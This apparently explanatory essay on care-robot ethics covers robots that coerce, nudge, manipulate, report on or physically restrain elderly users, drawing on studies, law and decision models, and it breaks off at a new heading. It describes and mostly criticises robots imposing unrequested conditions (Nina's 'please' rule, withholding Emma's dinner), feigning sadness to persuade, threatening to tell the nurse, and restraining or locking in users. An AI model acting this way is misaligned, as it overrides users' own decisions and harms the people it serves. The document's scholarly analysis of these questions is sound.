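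Some focus group participants thought she would have more visitors and keep her carers longer if she were nicer. Others saw nothing wrong with being rude to a machine, and a few thought shouting at the robot could be a harmless way to let off steam. Support for the robot's rule was strongest in the Dutch groups. A British participant quoted by Draper and colleagues found it "infantilising" to have to say "please" before getting a cup of tea.

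Draper and Sorell think the rule may be acceptable if it is part of a rehabilitation plan that Nina agreed to. They see a care robot as more than a servant, so the aims of rehabilitation can take priority over what its user wants at a given moment. They assume she knew about this function when she accepted the robot. But Nina now wants it removed, so her earlier consent can hardly justify keeping it indefinitely. Draper and Sorell also concede that it might be more appropriate for her daughter and the cleaners to stand up for themselves than to leave this to a robot.

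Saying "please" takes Nina almost no effort, but whether the rule coerces her depends on what happens if she doesn't say it. The stroke no longer affects her physical functioning, so she can make her own tea, and the rule is only annoying. Under the same rule, Emma would go without dinner. If the stroke has left Nina unable to control her tone, she cannot meet the condition, and the robot is withholding help because of a symptom. Participants also feared that the robot might mistake an urgent request for a rude one. This seems likely, since people in pain often forget to say "please".

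A milder design uses only disapproval. Researchers on the same project built a tablet that users could squeeze to summon the robot urgently. If someone squeezed it for every small task, the screen showed an annoyed face. The user could ignore the face and still get what she asked for.

### Reminders and nudges

Participants in all three countries liked the idea of a robot reminding people to take their medication. Draper and colleagues suggest this is because reminders help people carry out their own plans, while other prompts are attempts to decide what those plans should be. Marie intends to take her antibiotics, so she welcomes the reminder. But she has not forgotten her leg, so she learns nothing from a prompt about it except that the robot's programmers disagree with her about the cat.

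Repetition makes this worse. Marie might learn from the first prompt to walk that she has been sitting for two hours. The tenth gives her no new information and works, if at all, by making it unpleasant to stay in her chair. One participant imagined the robot appearing beside her every half hour during a thrilling film. A robot can keep prompting all day, whereas a human carer would eventually get tired or embarrassed.

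Some people want the robot to be persistent, though. A woman who had spent four months in a chair said that getting up hurts and takes a lot of persuasion, and she thought the robot should be more forthright. The number of reminders should therefore depend on what the user has asked for. The user should also be able to postpone reminders or turn them off, because if Marie can silence the robot only by walking, its reminder has become a condition.

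A nudge changes how someone encounters her options without removing any of them or making any much harder to choose. When Marie asks for water, the robot might first suggest going to the kitchen together and then offer to fetch it. When Emma asks what there is to drink, it might mention tea before whisky. Ordering the options this way is usually harmless, because the robot has to mention something first.

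Nudges become controlling when they depend on being hidden or serve someone else's interests. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy* describes manipulation as influence that is not fully transparent or not fully aligned with the user's own deliberation. Its examples include a robot that promotes its manufacturer's products.

The focus groups proposed both open and hidden nudges for Frank, a socially isolated man of 89 whose daughter wants him to join an online fishing forum. One participant suggested that she add the forum to the robot's functions and let him choose whether to try it. Another suggested that she show him the forum and pretend she had pressed the wrong button, which would mean lying to him. A useful test is whether a nudge would still work if the robot explained it to him.

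Draper and colleagues also criticise a friendlier technique, in which the robot responds to a refusal by offering to do the activity with the user. This may treat an adult's refusal as a child's request for company. Offering Marie something to hold on to makes sense if she won't walk because she is afraid of falling, but offering company doesn't address her reason if she is watching a film.

### Telling the nurse

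Marie's robot could correct what she tells the nurse, and many participants did not mind this. One older Dutch participant said that home carers pass on the same information, and a participant in Birmingham was comfortable with a robot recording and reporting her movements. Some carers saw little point in having a robot if they could not see such data.

But a home help sees Marie for an hour or so, while the robot may be there all day. Other patients can tell their nurse that they have been walking more, and the nurse can believe them or not. Marie loses this small freedom if the robot reports on her, though the nurse might treat her ulcers better if she knew the truth. As with María's robot, the user should decide whether to allow this, so Marie should know what the robot reports and to whom, and be able to stop it.

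A robot can also use a report to pressure the user, as when it tells Marie, "Walk with me or I will tell the nurse." A weekly summary puts less pressure on her if she has agreed to it and the nurse receives it whether or not Marie walks. The pressure also depends on what the nurse or clinic does with the information. If the nurse only talks to Marie about it, Marie can still refuse to walk. If the clinic takes the robot away after three bad weeks, the summary becomes a way of enforcing a condition. At least one experimental robot uses an algorithm to decide when to stop reminding a patient and notify her doctor instead.

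The groups recognised that emergencies are different when they considered Louis, a 75-year-old who falls regularly, usually gets up by himself and does not let the robot alert his relatives. Participants thought he was entitled to try to get up first, but they were uncomfortable with a robot that would never call for help, even if he could not get up.

Louis's case also raises the question of how to rank conflicting values. The project's ethicists had proposed autonomy, independence, enablement (helping people regain or keep their abilities), safety and social connectedness as the central values for care robots, and gave autonomy priority. Draper and colleagues found that the older participants also valued autonomy highly but often put safety first when somebody was at risk of serious harm. The groups disagreed on how serious the harm had to be.

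If Louis mainly dislikes people fussing over him, he could choose how long the robot waits before it calls someone, so that an alert would follow his decision. If he has considered that he might lie on the floor all night and still wants no call, an alert would override him. The participants' discomfort does not by itself show that overriding him would be right.

### Experiments with robots that press people

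The focus groups discussed only imaginary robots. Experimenters have also measured how people respond when a robot pressures them, though mostly outside care. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) showed 335 people videos of a small lift with room for either the participant or a humanoid delivery robot. They asked participants to imagine being in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. The robot said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and explained that it had to deliver food before it got cold. Participants who let it go first had to wait 30 seconds at their screens.

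The command made people accept and trust the robot less. It also caused more reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom. But Babel and colleagues found no significant difference in how many participants intended to let the robot go first.

This is weak evidence that commands work as well as polite requests. The researchers split the participants into six groups and compared the two wordings in three pairs of groups, each pair with only about 110 people. The polite request did better in all three comparisons, and the share of people who gave way ranged from 50% to 83% across the groups. The study may have been too small to detect a difference.

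The highest figure, 83%, came from people who had read that the robot would not always give way and then heard the polite request. Babel and colleagues infer that expectations matter more than wording, and that designers may need to change how people see robots. This could be dangerous in a home, because a user who expects to give way to her robot is easier to control. Babel and colleagues do add that people should perhaps always be able to refuse without fearing consequences such as shame.

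Another result is more relevant to Marie. Some participants intended to take the lift themselves and expected the robot to wait, but it went in anyway. Their average reactance score was 5.60 when the robot had asked politely and 5.48 when it had given a command. Participants who had been willing to let it go first scored 2.43 and 3.13 respectively. Asking politely seems to have done very little to reduce reactance when the robot then ignored the answer.

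In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) tested whether people take advice from a robot that is in charge. Thirty-two volunteers did memory and attention tasks with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Pepper played the experimenter for half of them. For the rest, a human ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that Pepper persuaded around 60% of both men and women as a helper, but only around 45% of the women and 25% of the men as the experimenter.

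Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered money for correct answers than when it took money away for wrong ones. This seems to favour offers over threats, but the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* says that the rewards came before the penalties. Participants may have become tired or learned to rely on themselves by the time they faced penalties. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may have felt an authoritative robot threatened their autonomy, but they also consider other explanations, such as people not seeing it as a legitimate authority.

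The volunteers were between 18 and 41 years old and had little at stake, since none of them depended on Pepper for water. A frail user might obey a bossy robot much more often, simply because she can't risk annoying whoever controls it. Nejat told Popular Science that older adults often comply with all of a robot's requests and say they enjoyed the experience, but add that the robot is not for them. High compliance is therefore poor evidence that a robot respects its users' wishes.

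Milder methods of persuasion may also be more effective. In an earlier study by Saunderson, emotional appeals worked best, such as the robot saying it would be sad if the person did not help, even though participants knew it had no such feelings. Young (2021), in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you*, warns that human-like design can make social robots "dangerously persuasive". If Marie's robot told her it would be sad to walk to the window alone, she might well get up, but her reason for doing so would be false.

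### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited anyone from selling, deploying or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions hold. The techniques must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. They must lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

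A second prohibition covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It applies even without deception but, like the first, only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Pretending to be sad is arguably deceptive, but Article 5 probably permits it here because a short walk to the window would not normally harm Marie. Using the same pretence to talk her out of calling a doctor would be different. Openly making Emma's dinner depend on her giving up whisky deceives nobody, so the first prohibition would probably not apply. The second might, because the condition exploits her disability, and going without food could seriously harm her. The deployer's lack of intent to exploit her would not be a defence, since an effect on her behaviour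 is enough.

According to the Act's preamble, these bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. A walking programme that Marie has agreed to would therefore be legal. Nina's robot would probably also be legal, even without her agreement, because she may resent having to say please but it is unlikely to cause her significant harm.

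## Physical force and restraint

Marie can ignore a reminder, and Emma can keep her bottle and go without dinner, but neither could do much if a robot took hold of her arm. *Granny and the robots*, a paper on the ethics of robots in elder care, describes Riba, a Japanese robot that can lift someone from a bed and carry her to a wheelchair. A robot that strong could presumably also hold her in the bed.

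### When stopping someone seems right

Suppose an elderly man out walking with his robot steps towards the road without noticing a lorry, and the robot is near enough to catch his sleeve. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, say of a similar case that anyone steering the robot by remote control would clearly be irresponsible not to stop him. It would be strange if the robot had to let him walk on merely because nobody was steering it.

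The example is persuasive because the lorry could kill him, there is no time to explain, and nobody else is close enough to help. He also doesn't know about the lorry, so, like the man on Mill's bridge, he doesn't want what is about to happen to him. If the danger were a bicycle at the far end of the street, the robot could just tell him. If his wife were walking beside him, she could probably judge better than the robot whether he had seen the lorry. If he had seen it and meant to step in front of it, the robot could no longer justify holding him because he was unaware of the danger. It might still hold him briefly to protect the driver, or until somebody could find out whether he was capable of making that decision.

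A robot can often prevent a disaster without using force. *Granny and the robots* asks whether a robot should obey an elderly person who orders it to throw her off a balcony. In that case, the robot only has to refuse. But if she climbs over the railing herself, refusing will not protect her, and the robot must either hold her or let her fall.

Sharkey and Sharkey also give less dramatic examples, in which the robot takes matches out of someone's hands, gets between her and a gas stove, or gently restrains her. The harm in these cases is less certain and less immediate than in a dramatic rescue. Someone holding matches is in danger next to a pool of petrol but not next to a birthday cake, and most situations involving matches are more like the second.

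### The slide towards "authoritarian robotics"

This is why Sharkey and Sharkey warn that restraining people to keep them from harm could be a slippery slope toward "authoritarian robotics". They doubt that we can trust a robot's sensors and software to tell which activities are dangerous. In one of their examples, which is close to Emma's case, a robot takes a bottle of alcohol from an elderly woman so that she won't get drunk and fall.

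Sharkey and Sharkey also describe how much the right response depends on the person. If an elderly woman opens a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives, a carer should not leap on her. If doctors have diagnosed her as severely suicidal, restraining her may be a duty. If she has dementia but is well enough to live at home, even a warning could be inappropriate and irritating. A robot can follow a rule about knives, but programmers can't foresee every situation in which someone opens a drawer, and Sharkey and Sharkey think robots are bad at working out what people intend. They note that humans are already skilled at this at twelve months old.

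This last point is weaker now, because software for interpreting images and speech has improved greatly since 2012. A current system might well recognise that the woman with the knives is about to slice a loaf. Better recognition solves only part of the problem, however. The robot that takes the bottle may be right that its user is likely to fall, but that is not sufficient reason to use force if she has the capacity to decide for herself.

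Anyone who makes a slippery slope argument should give some reason to expect the slide. *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care* argues that ethicists who oppose care robots have not shown that their worst cases are likely. It uses the example of a forest to show that a worst case can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely. If each falling tree has a 90% chance of knocking over the next, on average only ten trees fall, and the chance that a fiftieth falls is about 0.6%.

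The arithmetic is correct, but it is less reassuring when the bad outcome is only a few steps away. A deployer might begin with a robot that stops people walking into traffic, then have it block the cellar stairs, then stop them climbing on chairs, and then take away their whisky. If each of the last three steps has a 90% chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the last is 73%. These numbers are also invented, and people can decide not to take the next step. But there is some reason to expect pressure to take it. Sharkey and Sharkey predict that companies will want robots to supervise people without a carer present so that carers can be away for longer, and every danger the robot can deal with by itself makes a longer absence easier to defend.

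One way to stop the slide is to fix in advance how serious the harm must be before a robot may intervene. In *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (Robohub, 2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell considers an older person who wants to take a steep walk. She may rationally prefer the after-effects of a fall to having other people constantly monitor her and insulate her from danger. Sorell thinks that as long as only minor injury results, everyone, including robots, should respect a competent adult's decision, neither preventing her from acting nor telling others about it.

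Sorell's limit would stop the robot from using force on many people, but it is hard to apply before the walk. The same fall can cause a bruise or a broken hip, and the robot has to decide while the user is still putting on her shoes. The limit also leaves open what to do when serious injury is possible, which for a frail person is nearly always. It is better to read it as a minimum that rules out force when the possible harm is less than serious. Even when the possible harm is serious, a competent person's decision still counts, as Mill would have insisted.

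### Acting on things and acting on people

A robot can often remove a danger without touching anyone. It can turn off a cooker that a woman has left on, but if she climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard, it would have to hold her or lift her down. *Granny and the robots* mentions both possibilities. The difference seems important because she can turn the cooker back on if the robot was wrong to turn it off. Wrongly restraining her could bruise her, frighten her or make her fall, and she cannot break free if the robot is stronger than she is.

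Acting on things is therefore usually milder than acting on the person, but there are exceptions. Switching off a man's wheelchair strands him as effectively as holding his legs. If someone won't let go of a box of matches, the robot has to force her fingers open to take it. A robot parked in a doorway can keep a person in the room without touching them.

The hardest case is a person with dementia who leaves home at night, where acting on a thing can be harsher than acting on the person. A man in pyjamas might try to go out at two in the morning in January. He could freeze, or he could walk to the corner and come back. A robot could lock the door, or it could hold his sleeve for a few seconds while telling him that it is night and snowing. Locking the door acts only on a thing, but it confines him until somebody opens it and could kill him in a fire. He may hardly notice the hand on his sleeve,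 even though it acts on him directly.

Whether a robot acts on an object or on the user's body is a good first guide to whether it is restraining them, but the effect on the user's movements, how long it lasts, and whether they can undo it matter more. By that standard, locking the front door counts as restraint, as holding the user back with a robot arm does, but switching off a cooker that the user can turn back on does not.

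Technology can also help a person without using force. *Granny and the robots* reports on a smart home that Orpwood and colleagues developed in 2008 for a man with dementia. They recorded his behaviour in detail and consulted his daughter and care workers. The system turned off the cooker and taps if he left them running for some time, but he could override it. When he got out of bed at night, it turned on the toilet light and a voice suggested that he go there. If he went near the door of the flat, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted care staff in the building.

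He became more continent and slept better, and the system never locked him in. However, this was only one man, and his home contained no robot. The system also relied on staff who could come after him, so the same design would be much less safe in a farmhouse where the nearest carer is an hour away. The daughter's recorded voice is also a problem if he takes it to mean that she is in the flat, because he would then be going back to bed because of a false belief.

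*Granny and the robots* suggests that a future robot might follow a person outside, tell carers where he is, and encourage or guide him home. He could then take his walk and still get help if he fell. This becomes more worrying if the robot's guidance stops him from ever leaving home, which the paper compares to imprisonment at home without trial.

### What English law counts as restraint

The Mental Capacity Act defines restraint without relying on the contrast between things and people. Under the Act, a carer restrains someone by using force, or threatening to use it, to do something that the person resists. A carer also restrains someone by restricting her liberty of movement, whether or not she resists.

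This definition of restraint is wider than the everyday meaning. Locking the front door or parking a robot in the man's doorway is restraint, even if he sleeps through the night and never tries to leave. The definition also covers threats of force, so it includes some of what philosophers call coercion. Turning off the cooker is not restraint, because it neither overcomes resistance nor limits where anyone can go. Taking the glass from Emma's hand is restraint if she holds on to it.

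Restraining someone who lacks capacity can be lawful, but the Act adds two conditions to the usual ones that the carer reasonably believes the person lacks capacity and that the act is in her best interests:

1. The carer must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person.
2. The restraint must be a proportionate response to how likely that harm is and how serious it would be.

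Both conditions are reasons not to adopt a general rule for the man at the door. Restraint is not necessary if his daughter's voice is enough to send him back to bed. On a warm night in an enclosed garden, harm may be so unlikely that even a brief hold would be disproportionate. In a snowstorm beside a main road, holding his sleeve until a neighbour arrives could easily be proportionate, but that would not justify locking him in every night until spring. If the restrictions amount to depriving him of his liberty, meeting these two conditions is not enough, and somebody has to obtain separate authorisation, for instance from the Court of Protection.

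Sharkey and Sharkey have this kind of safeguard in mind when they point out that legal procedures already exist for restricting people's liberty to protect them. They fear that technology could erode the right to liberty covertly, without due process. For example, a family would normally discuss locking up an elderly man, and perhaps ask a social worker about it, but they might tick a box marked "night safety mode" in a second without realising that they had done the same thing.

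As with capacity, a rule written in advance cannot replace a carer's reasonable belief about a particular man on a particular night. A nurse who watches through the robot's camera and tells it to hold his sleeve can form that belief and defend it afterwards. A rule as narrow as stopping him from stepping in front of a lorry may be an exception.

These conditions apply only to people who lack capacity. If Emma has capacity, they do not permit anyone to use force on her, and a clinic could not defend taking her whisky by showing that doing so was necessary and proportionate.

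### What people think of a robot that uses force

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, asked people to judge a robot that medicates a patient against the patient's will. They started with interviews, in which an anthropologist read a story about such a robot nurse to 30 residents aged 69 to 97 from nine homes for elderly people in southern Finland.

The residents mostly reacted with aversion and fear. Many were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the interviewer asked how they would feel about a human nurse, some thought it would be worse, because a human would knowingly violate the patient's autonomy. Many others said one could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons or appeal to her empathy. About two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did.

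A few residents who needed the most care were less disturbed and "supposed they would get used to anything". A deployer should not take this as acceptance, because someone can stop expecting control over her life without agreeing to give it up. The difference matters because a robot would probably handle these residents more than anyone else.

Four experiments followed. The paper reports 2,150 participants in total, but the samples it describes add up to 2,103 recruited and about 1,880 analysed. The basic story takes place in a Finnish hospital in 2035. A patient in compulsory treatment refuses to take a medicine, and the chief physician tells the nurse that the patient must have it. The nurse knows that the medicine is not absolutely necessary.

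The experimenters varied whether the nurse was a human called Lena or a robot with a similar name, and whether the nurse forced the patient to take the medicine or disobeyed the doctor. Each participant read one of the four resulting versions, then rated ten statements from 1 to 7, for instance that the nurse's actions were morally right or that they were inhumane. The researchers combined the ratings into a score on which higher numbers mean greater approval.

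In Study 2, with 135 visitors to a public library, participants approved less of forcing the patient than of leaving the patient unmedicated. They rated the robot nurse 0.97 points lower than the human nurse for using force, but their ratings of the two did not differ significantly when the nurse respected the patient's refusal. Each later experiment changed one more detail to see whether the gap would disappear.

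| Experiment | People analysed | What else varied | How much lower the robot scored than the human when using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Study 3 | 981 | Nurse competent or incompetent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| Study 4 | 267 | Patient unchanged or dead the next day | 0.56 if unchanged, 0.70 if dead |
| Study 5 | 500 | Order from a human doctor or an AI doctor | 1.44 across both |

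The gap remained after every change. Assumptions about the robot's competence, expected harm to the patient, and who gives the robot orders therefore do not seem to fully explain why people object to its use of force. Laakasuo and colleagues did not establish the reason, but the interviews suggest that people may object because a patient cannot reason with a robot or ask it to explain itself. People might therefore rate a robot more favorably if it could hold a real conversation, but no participants in these experiments read about such a robot.

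Emma orders the whisky herself, so her robot follows her decision by obeying. In the Finnish story the order comes from the doctor, so the nurse protects the patient's autonomy by refusing it. The results therefore don't show that Emma's robot should refuse her order. Laakasuo and colleagues infer that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of moral principles. But in their stories the nurse used force only when obeying the order, so participants may have disliked the force rather than the obedience. A further study could separate the two by adding a story in which the doctor orders the nurse to leave the patient alone and the nurse medicates the patient anyway.

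The story also doesn't test the strongest case for force. The medicine is useful but not essential, nobody is about to die, and the hospital presumably has other staff. Participants who condemned the robot for holding down this patient might still want it to pull a man out of the path of a lorry.

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, studied a case without physical force. Their 524 participants, mainly from Brazil and Portugal, read about a human or robot healthcare agent whose patient refuses medication. The agent explained either what the patient would gain by taking it or lose by not taking it, and then either accepted the refusal or put the patient's health first and did not accept it. Participants found agents who accepted the refusal more morally acceptable and warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than agents who did not.

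This result is awkward for anyone who designs robots by surveying users, because a company would have reason to make its robot overrule people if it wanted a high trust score, but to make it give way if it wanted moral approval. People can trust someone to look after their health while disapproving of how she does it. The sample is a poor guide to the public in either country, though, because Soares and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and social networks and excluded 317 of the original 841 participants for missing answers or a failed attention check.

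The most detailed evidence on what people would permit a robot to do comes from an online survey of 223 people in the United States, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite. In the survey's scenario, Annie refuses a medicine that would prevent an illness, which ranged from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. Respondents marked which of the robot's possible responses they considered permissible: accepting her decision, asking again, refusing her other orders until she took the medicine, cutting off her television and internet, blocking her doorway, or restraining her and medicating her by force.

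For every illness, respondents widely accepted the robot asking her again and agreed that it should not restrain her. They also mostly rejected cutting off her entertainment or blocking her doorway for the four less severe illnesses, but disagreed about these measures for severe depression, severe Parkinson's disease and acute schizophrenia. The survey's clearest results therefore concern cases that few people would find difficult, and it is least helpful where a carer would most want advice. The researchers concluded that a robot should never restrain anyone, but this rule goes further than their questions did, because none of the illnesses was fatal.

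Studies that use vignettes, or short invented stories, have a limit that larger samples would not remove, because the stories supply facts that a robot would have to discover. Participants in the Finnish experiments knew that the medicine was dispensable, and respondents to the American survey knew which illness Annie would get. A robot facing a man in pyjamas at two in the morning would have to judge whether he was confused, how cold it was outside and whether he would turn back by himself. People's approval of a rule does not show how often the robot would get this wrong, or how many people it would injure by grabbing them. Measuring that would require trials with real machines, and it is hard to see how a researcher could ethically let a robot seize a frail person. Tests with dummies or healthy volunteers could measure the strength of the grip and the risk of a fall, but volunteers would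 know why the robot was holding them and that it would let go, so they might not react as a confused person would.

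## How robots are programmed to decide whether to obey

Before a service robot receives its first order, its programmers have decided which actions it can choose from and what rule it uses to choose. The list of actions matters because a robot that can only speak and send e-mails cannot hold anybody in bed, however little weight its rule gives to the user's wishes.

The best-known designs date from 2010 to 2023, and most are prototypes or mathematical models. Language models have since surpassed their speech and reasoning software, but the designs are still worth studying because readers can see exactly where the user's wishes enter the calculation.

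### Five checks on an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five questions that a robot should answer before it accepts an order:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do this?
2. Ability: is it physically able to do it, both now and normally?
3. Timing: can it do it right now, given its other goals?
4. Role: does its social role oblige it to do this?
5. Permissibility: would doing it violate a norm?

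If the answer on knowledge, ability or timing is no, the robot is unable to carry out the order or has to delay it. Only role and permissibility can lead to a refusal in the strict sense. The software combines these two checks in one line of logic:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a requested action as a goal if it is obliged to do it and has no permission to leave it undone. Obligations depend on the role of the person giving the order. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do most things, but only an administrator can oblige it to do those on a reserved list. Only one rule, a safety rule, permits the robot to leave an action undone, and it covers any action that could harm any agent, including the robot.

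Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the checks on Nao, a small humanoid robot that stood on a table. It sat down and stood up when told to. When a person told it to walk forward, it said it could not because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot said that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked forward when next told to.

The robot gave two different replies because a different part of the software stopped it each time. The first time, it accepted the order and began its walking routine, which switched on the sonar and detected the edge. The robot stored this fact in its memory, so when the order came again, the safety rule blocked the order before the routine could start. The promise then created an exception to the rule. In another demonstration, the robot refused an order because the speaker did not have the right role.

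These were demonstrations rather than tests with users, and the programmers had written the robot's explanations by hand. A later Scientific American article, *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, explicitly includes needless damage to the robot itself in the check on whether an order is permissible.

This design does not represent the user's autonomy separately. It records what she wants and her role, but not whether the matter is hers to decide. Like Asimov's First Law, the safety rule does not distinguish harm to Emma herself from harm to a neighbour. The word "possibly" also makes the rule very broad, so in practice much depends on which harms the programmers list.

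Exceptions are the most promising part of the design, but accepting a risk is different from promising to catch the robot, which removes the danger. If Emma says that she knows what whisky does to her liver and wants it anyway, the danger remains, and her statement matters only because the liver is hers. A designer would have to write a separate exception for risks that a capable user accepts for herself. Even then, a clinic could put alcohol on the administrator's list, and the robot would reject Emma's order because of her role before it checked for harm.

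The strongest thing this robot can do to her is say no. It attaches no penalty to her order and does not touch her.

### EthEl and the medicine

In an earlier demonstration with Nao, the user was the one refusing. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, programmed the robot to find a patient, bring her a medicine and remind her to take it. If she refuses, the robot can remind her again, accept her decision or e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor. They believed this was the first robot to act on an ethical principle. They named the full version they had in mind EthEl, for "ethical elder care robot".

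The robot balances three duties: making sure the patient benefits from the medicine, preventing the harm that might follow if she skips it, and respecting her autonomy. The overseer enters the time for the medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, and the greatest good it could do and how long she would take to lose that benefit. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, which changes over time. It might accept her refusal of a mild painkiller all afternoon, but it would probably e-mail the doctor much sooner if she refused insulin.

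Anderson and Anderson gave a machine-learning program a set of cases in which people had already judged which action was right, and the program derived a general rule for balancing the duties. Under this rule, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or severely violate its duty to promote her welfare.

A later version of the robot chose among six actions and scored each on seven duties. The table shows its scores at a moment when it had a reminder to give. The table omits three duties, including preventing harm, on which every action scored zero.

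| Action | Keeping commitments | Staying ready for work | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chose to remind the patient. Recharging, reminding and looking for a task all have a total score of −1, so the robot could not have made this choice by adding up the scores and needs a rule about which differences matter most. Compared with notifying the overseer, reminding scores two points better on both commitments and autonomy, and one point worse on readiness. If the patient kept refusing and harm became likely, every action except notifying could lose points for failing to prevent harm, and under the rule the robot might then e-mail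 the overseer.

The robot therefore treats autonomy as a number to weigh against other numbers. Notifying the overseer counts as twice the loss of autonomy that warning the patient does, and this ratio is the same for every patient, although one may be glad that her doctor knows and another may dread the phone call that follows. The harm and benefit figures also come from the overseer. If a woman skips a tablet because it makes her too drowsy to read, the calculation does not include that reason.

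The rule also protects the patient's autonomy less than an earlier one did. According to Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues in *Moral Coppélia*, the Andersons previously held that a carer should challenge a patient's decision only if the patient could not make it fully autonomously, for instance because of an irrational fear, and there was also harm or a severe loss of benefit. The robot's rule drops the condition about the patient's ability to decide, although the Andersons assume that its patients are competent adults. A competent patient can therefore delay the robot's next step by refusing, but cannot prevent it.

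The robot is mild only because its list of actions is limited. It can "challenge" a patient's decision by reminding her or reporting on her, and reporting is the strongest action it can take. If someone added locking the door to the list and kept the same rule, the robot could lock in a competent adult to prevent harm.

Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on their own where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. This limit would help Emma, because ethicists certainly disagree about whether her robot should bring her whisky. But the robot still has to do something when she gives the order, and if it waits for advice, the effect on her that evening is the same as if it had refused.

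### Restricting a person now to make her freer later

EthEl's designers weighed a patient's autonomy against her welfare. *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy*, a 2013 paper by Pontier and Widdershoven, describes a system that can weigh one part of her autonomy against another. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference by others, and positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice that fits one's own values. The paper suggests the system may be useful when a robot has to restrict a patient's negative autonomy to promote her positive autonomy, for example when it tries to get her to make a healthier choice.

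Pontier and colleagues give the formulas, in which every quantity lies between 0 and 1:

Autonomy = Positive autonomy × Negative autonomy

Positive autonomy = Information × Cognitive functioning × Reflection

Negative autonomy = a weighted sum of Privacy, Mental integrity and Physical integrity

They multiply the parts of autonomy when they think each one is indispensable. For example, someone who has no information about a decision cannot make it autonomously, however clever she is. They add the parts when a person can lose one and still have another, since someone without privacy may still keep some control over her life.

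Suppose Emma scores 0.9 for information, 0.8 for cognitive functioning and only 0.5 for reflection, because she rarely stops to think before she drinks. Her positive autonomy is 0.36. If nobody interferes with her, her negative autonomy is 1, so her total is also 0.36. A rehabilitation clinic then restricts her for six weeks, halving her negative autonomy and lowering her total to 0.18. If her reflection rises to 0.9 by the time she leaves, her total becomes 0.65. Averaged over the year, she scores about 0.59 with the clinic and 0.36 without it. I have invented these values, but rehabilitation is Pontier and colleagues' own example of a restriction that can raise a person's autonomy over time.

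The idea is attractive in mild cases. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, describe a vehicle for child patients that does not always steer them around obstacles, because a therapist wants them to learn to steer. The child gets less help at first but gains a skill, and the method would still work if someone explained it to her.

Positive autonomy also differs from good health. Pontier and colleagues point out that people who reflect may still choose a risk, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they refuse blood transfusions. If Emma had thought carefully about her drinking and still wanted whisky, her positive autonomy would already be high. Restricting her would then do more harm and could achieve little.

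But the formulas can also justify coercion. They contain no term for consent, so a woman who checks herself into a clinic gets the same score as one whose family forces her to go, if the restrictions affect her privacy and integrity equally. Because the formula multiplies the two kinds of autonomy, restrictions also lower the score least for the people least able to resist them. Halving negative autonomy lowers Emma's score by 0.18 points, but it would lower the score of someone with a positive autonomy of 0.9 by as much as 0.45. It would not reduce the score of a man with dementia whose reflection is 0, since his autonomy is already 0. He would have to rely on the system's other principles, such as the duty not to harm him.

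The same problem arises with threats. A robot that refused to serve Emma dinner unless she gave up whisky would not interfere with her body or her privacy. If the three parts of negative autonomy have equal weights, her negative autonomy would still be two thirds even if the threat reduced her mental integrity to 0. A modest improvement in her reflection could make up for the loss.

In simulations, the system reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists in six medical cases and as Dutch judges in a number of health-law cases. In some of the court cases, the long-term gain in positive autonomy outweighed the short-term loss of negative autonomy, and Pontier and colleagues write that "judicial coercion seemed to be justified". Coercion may have been justified in those cases, but a judge can hear from the patient and has to give reasons, and another court can correct the result. A program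 that predicts the verdict does not acquire the judge's authority to impose it. The program also needs numerical values for things like reflection, which a robot cannot measure directly with a sensor.

The strongest action such a system could take toward a user again depends on its list of actions. If force were on the list and were expected to lead to enough reflection later, the formulas would not stop the system from choosing it.

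### When disobedience serves the user better

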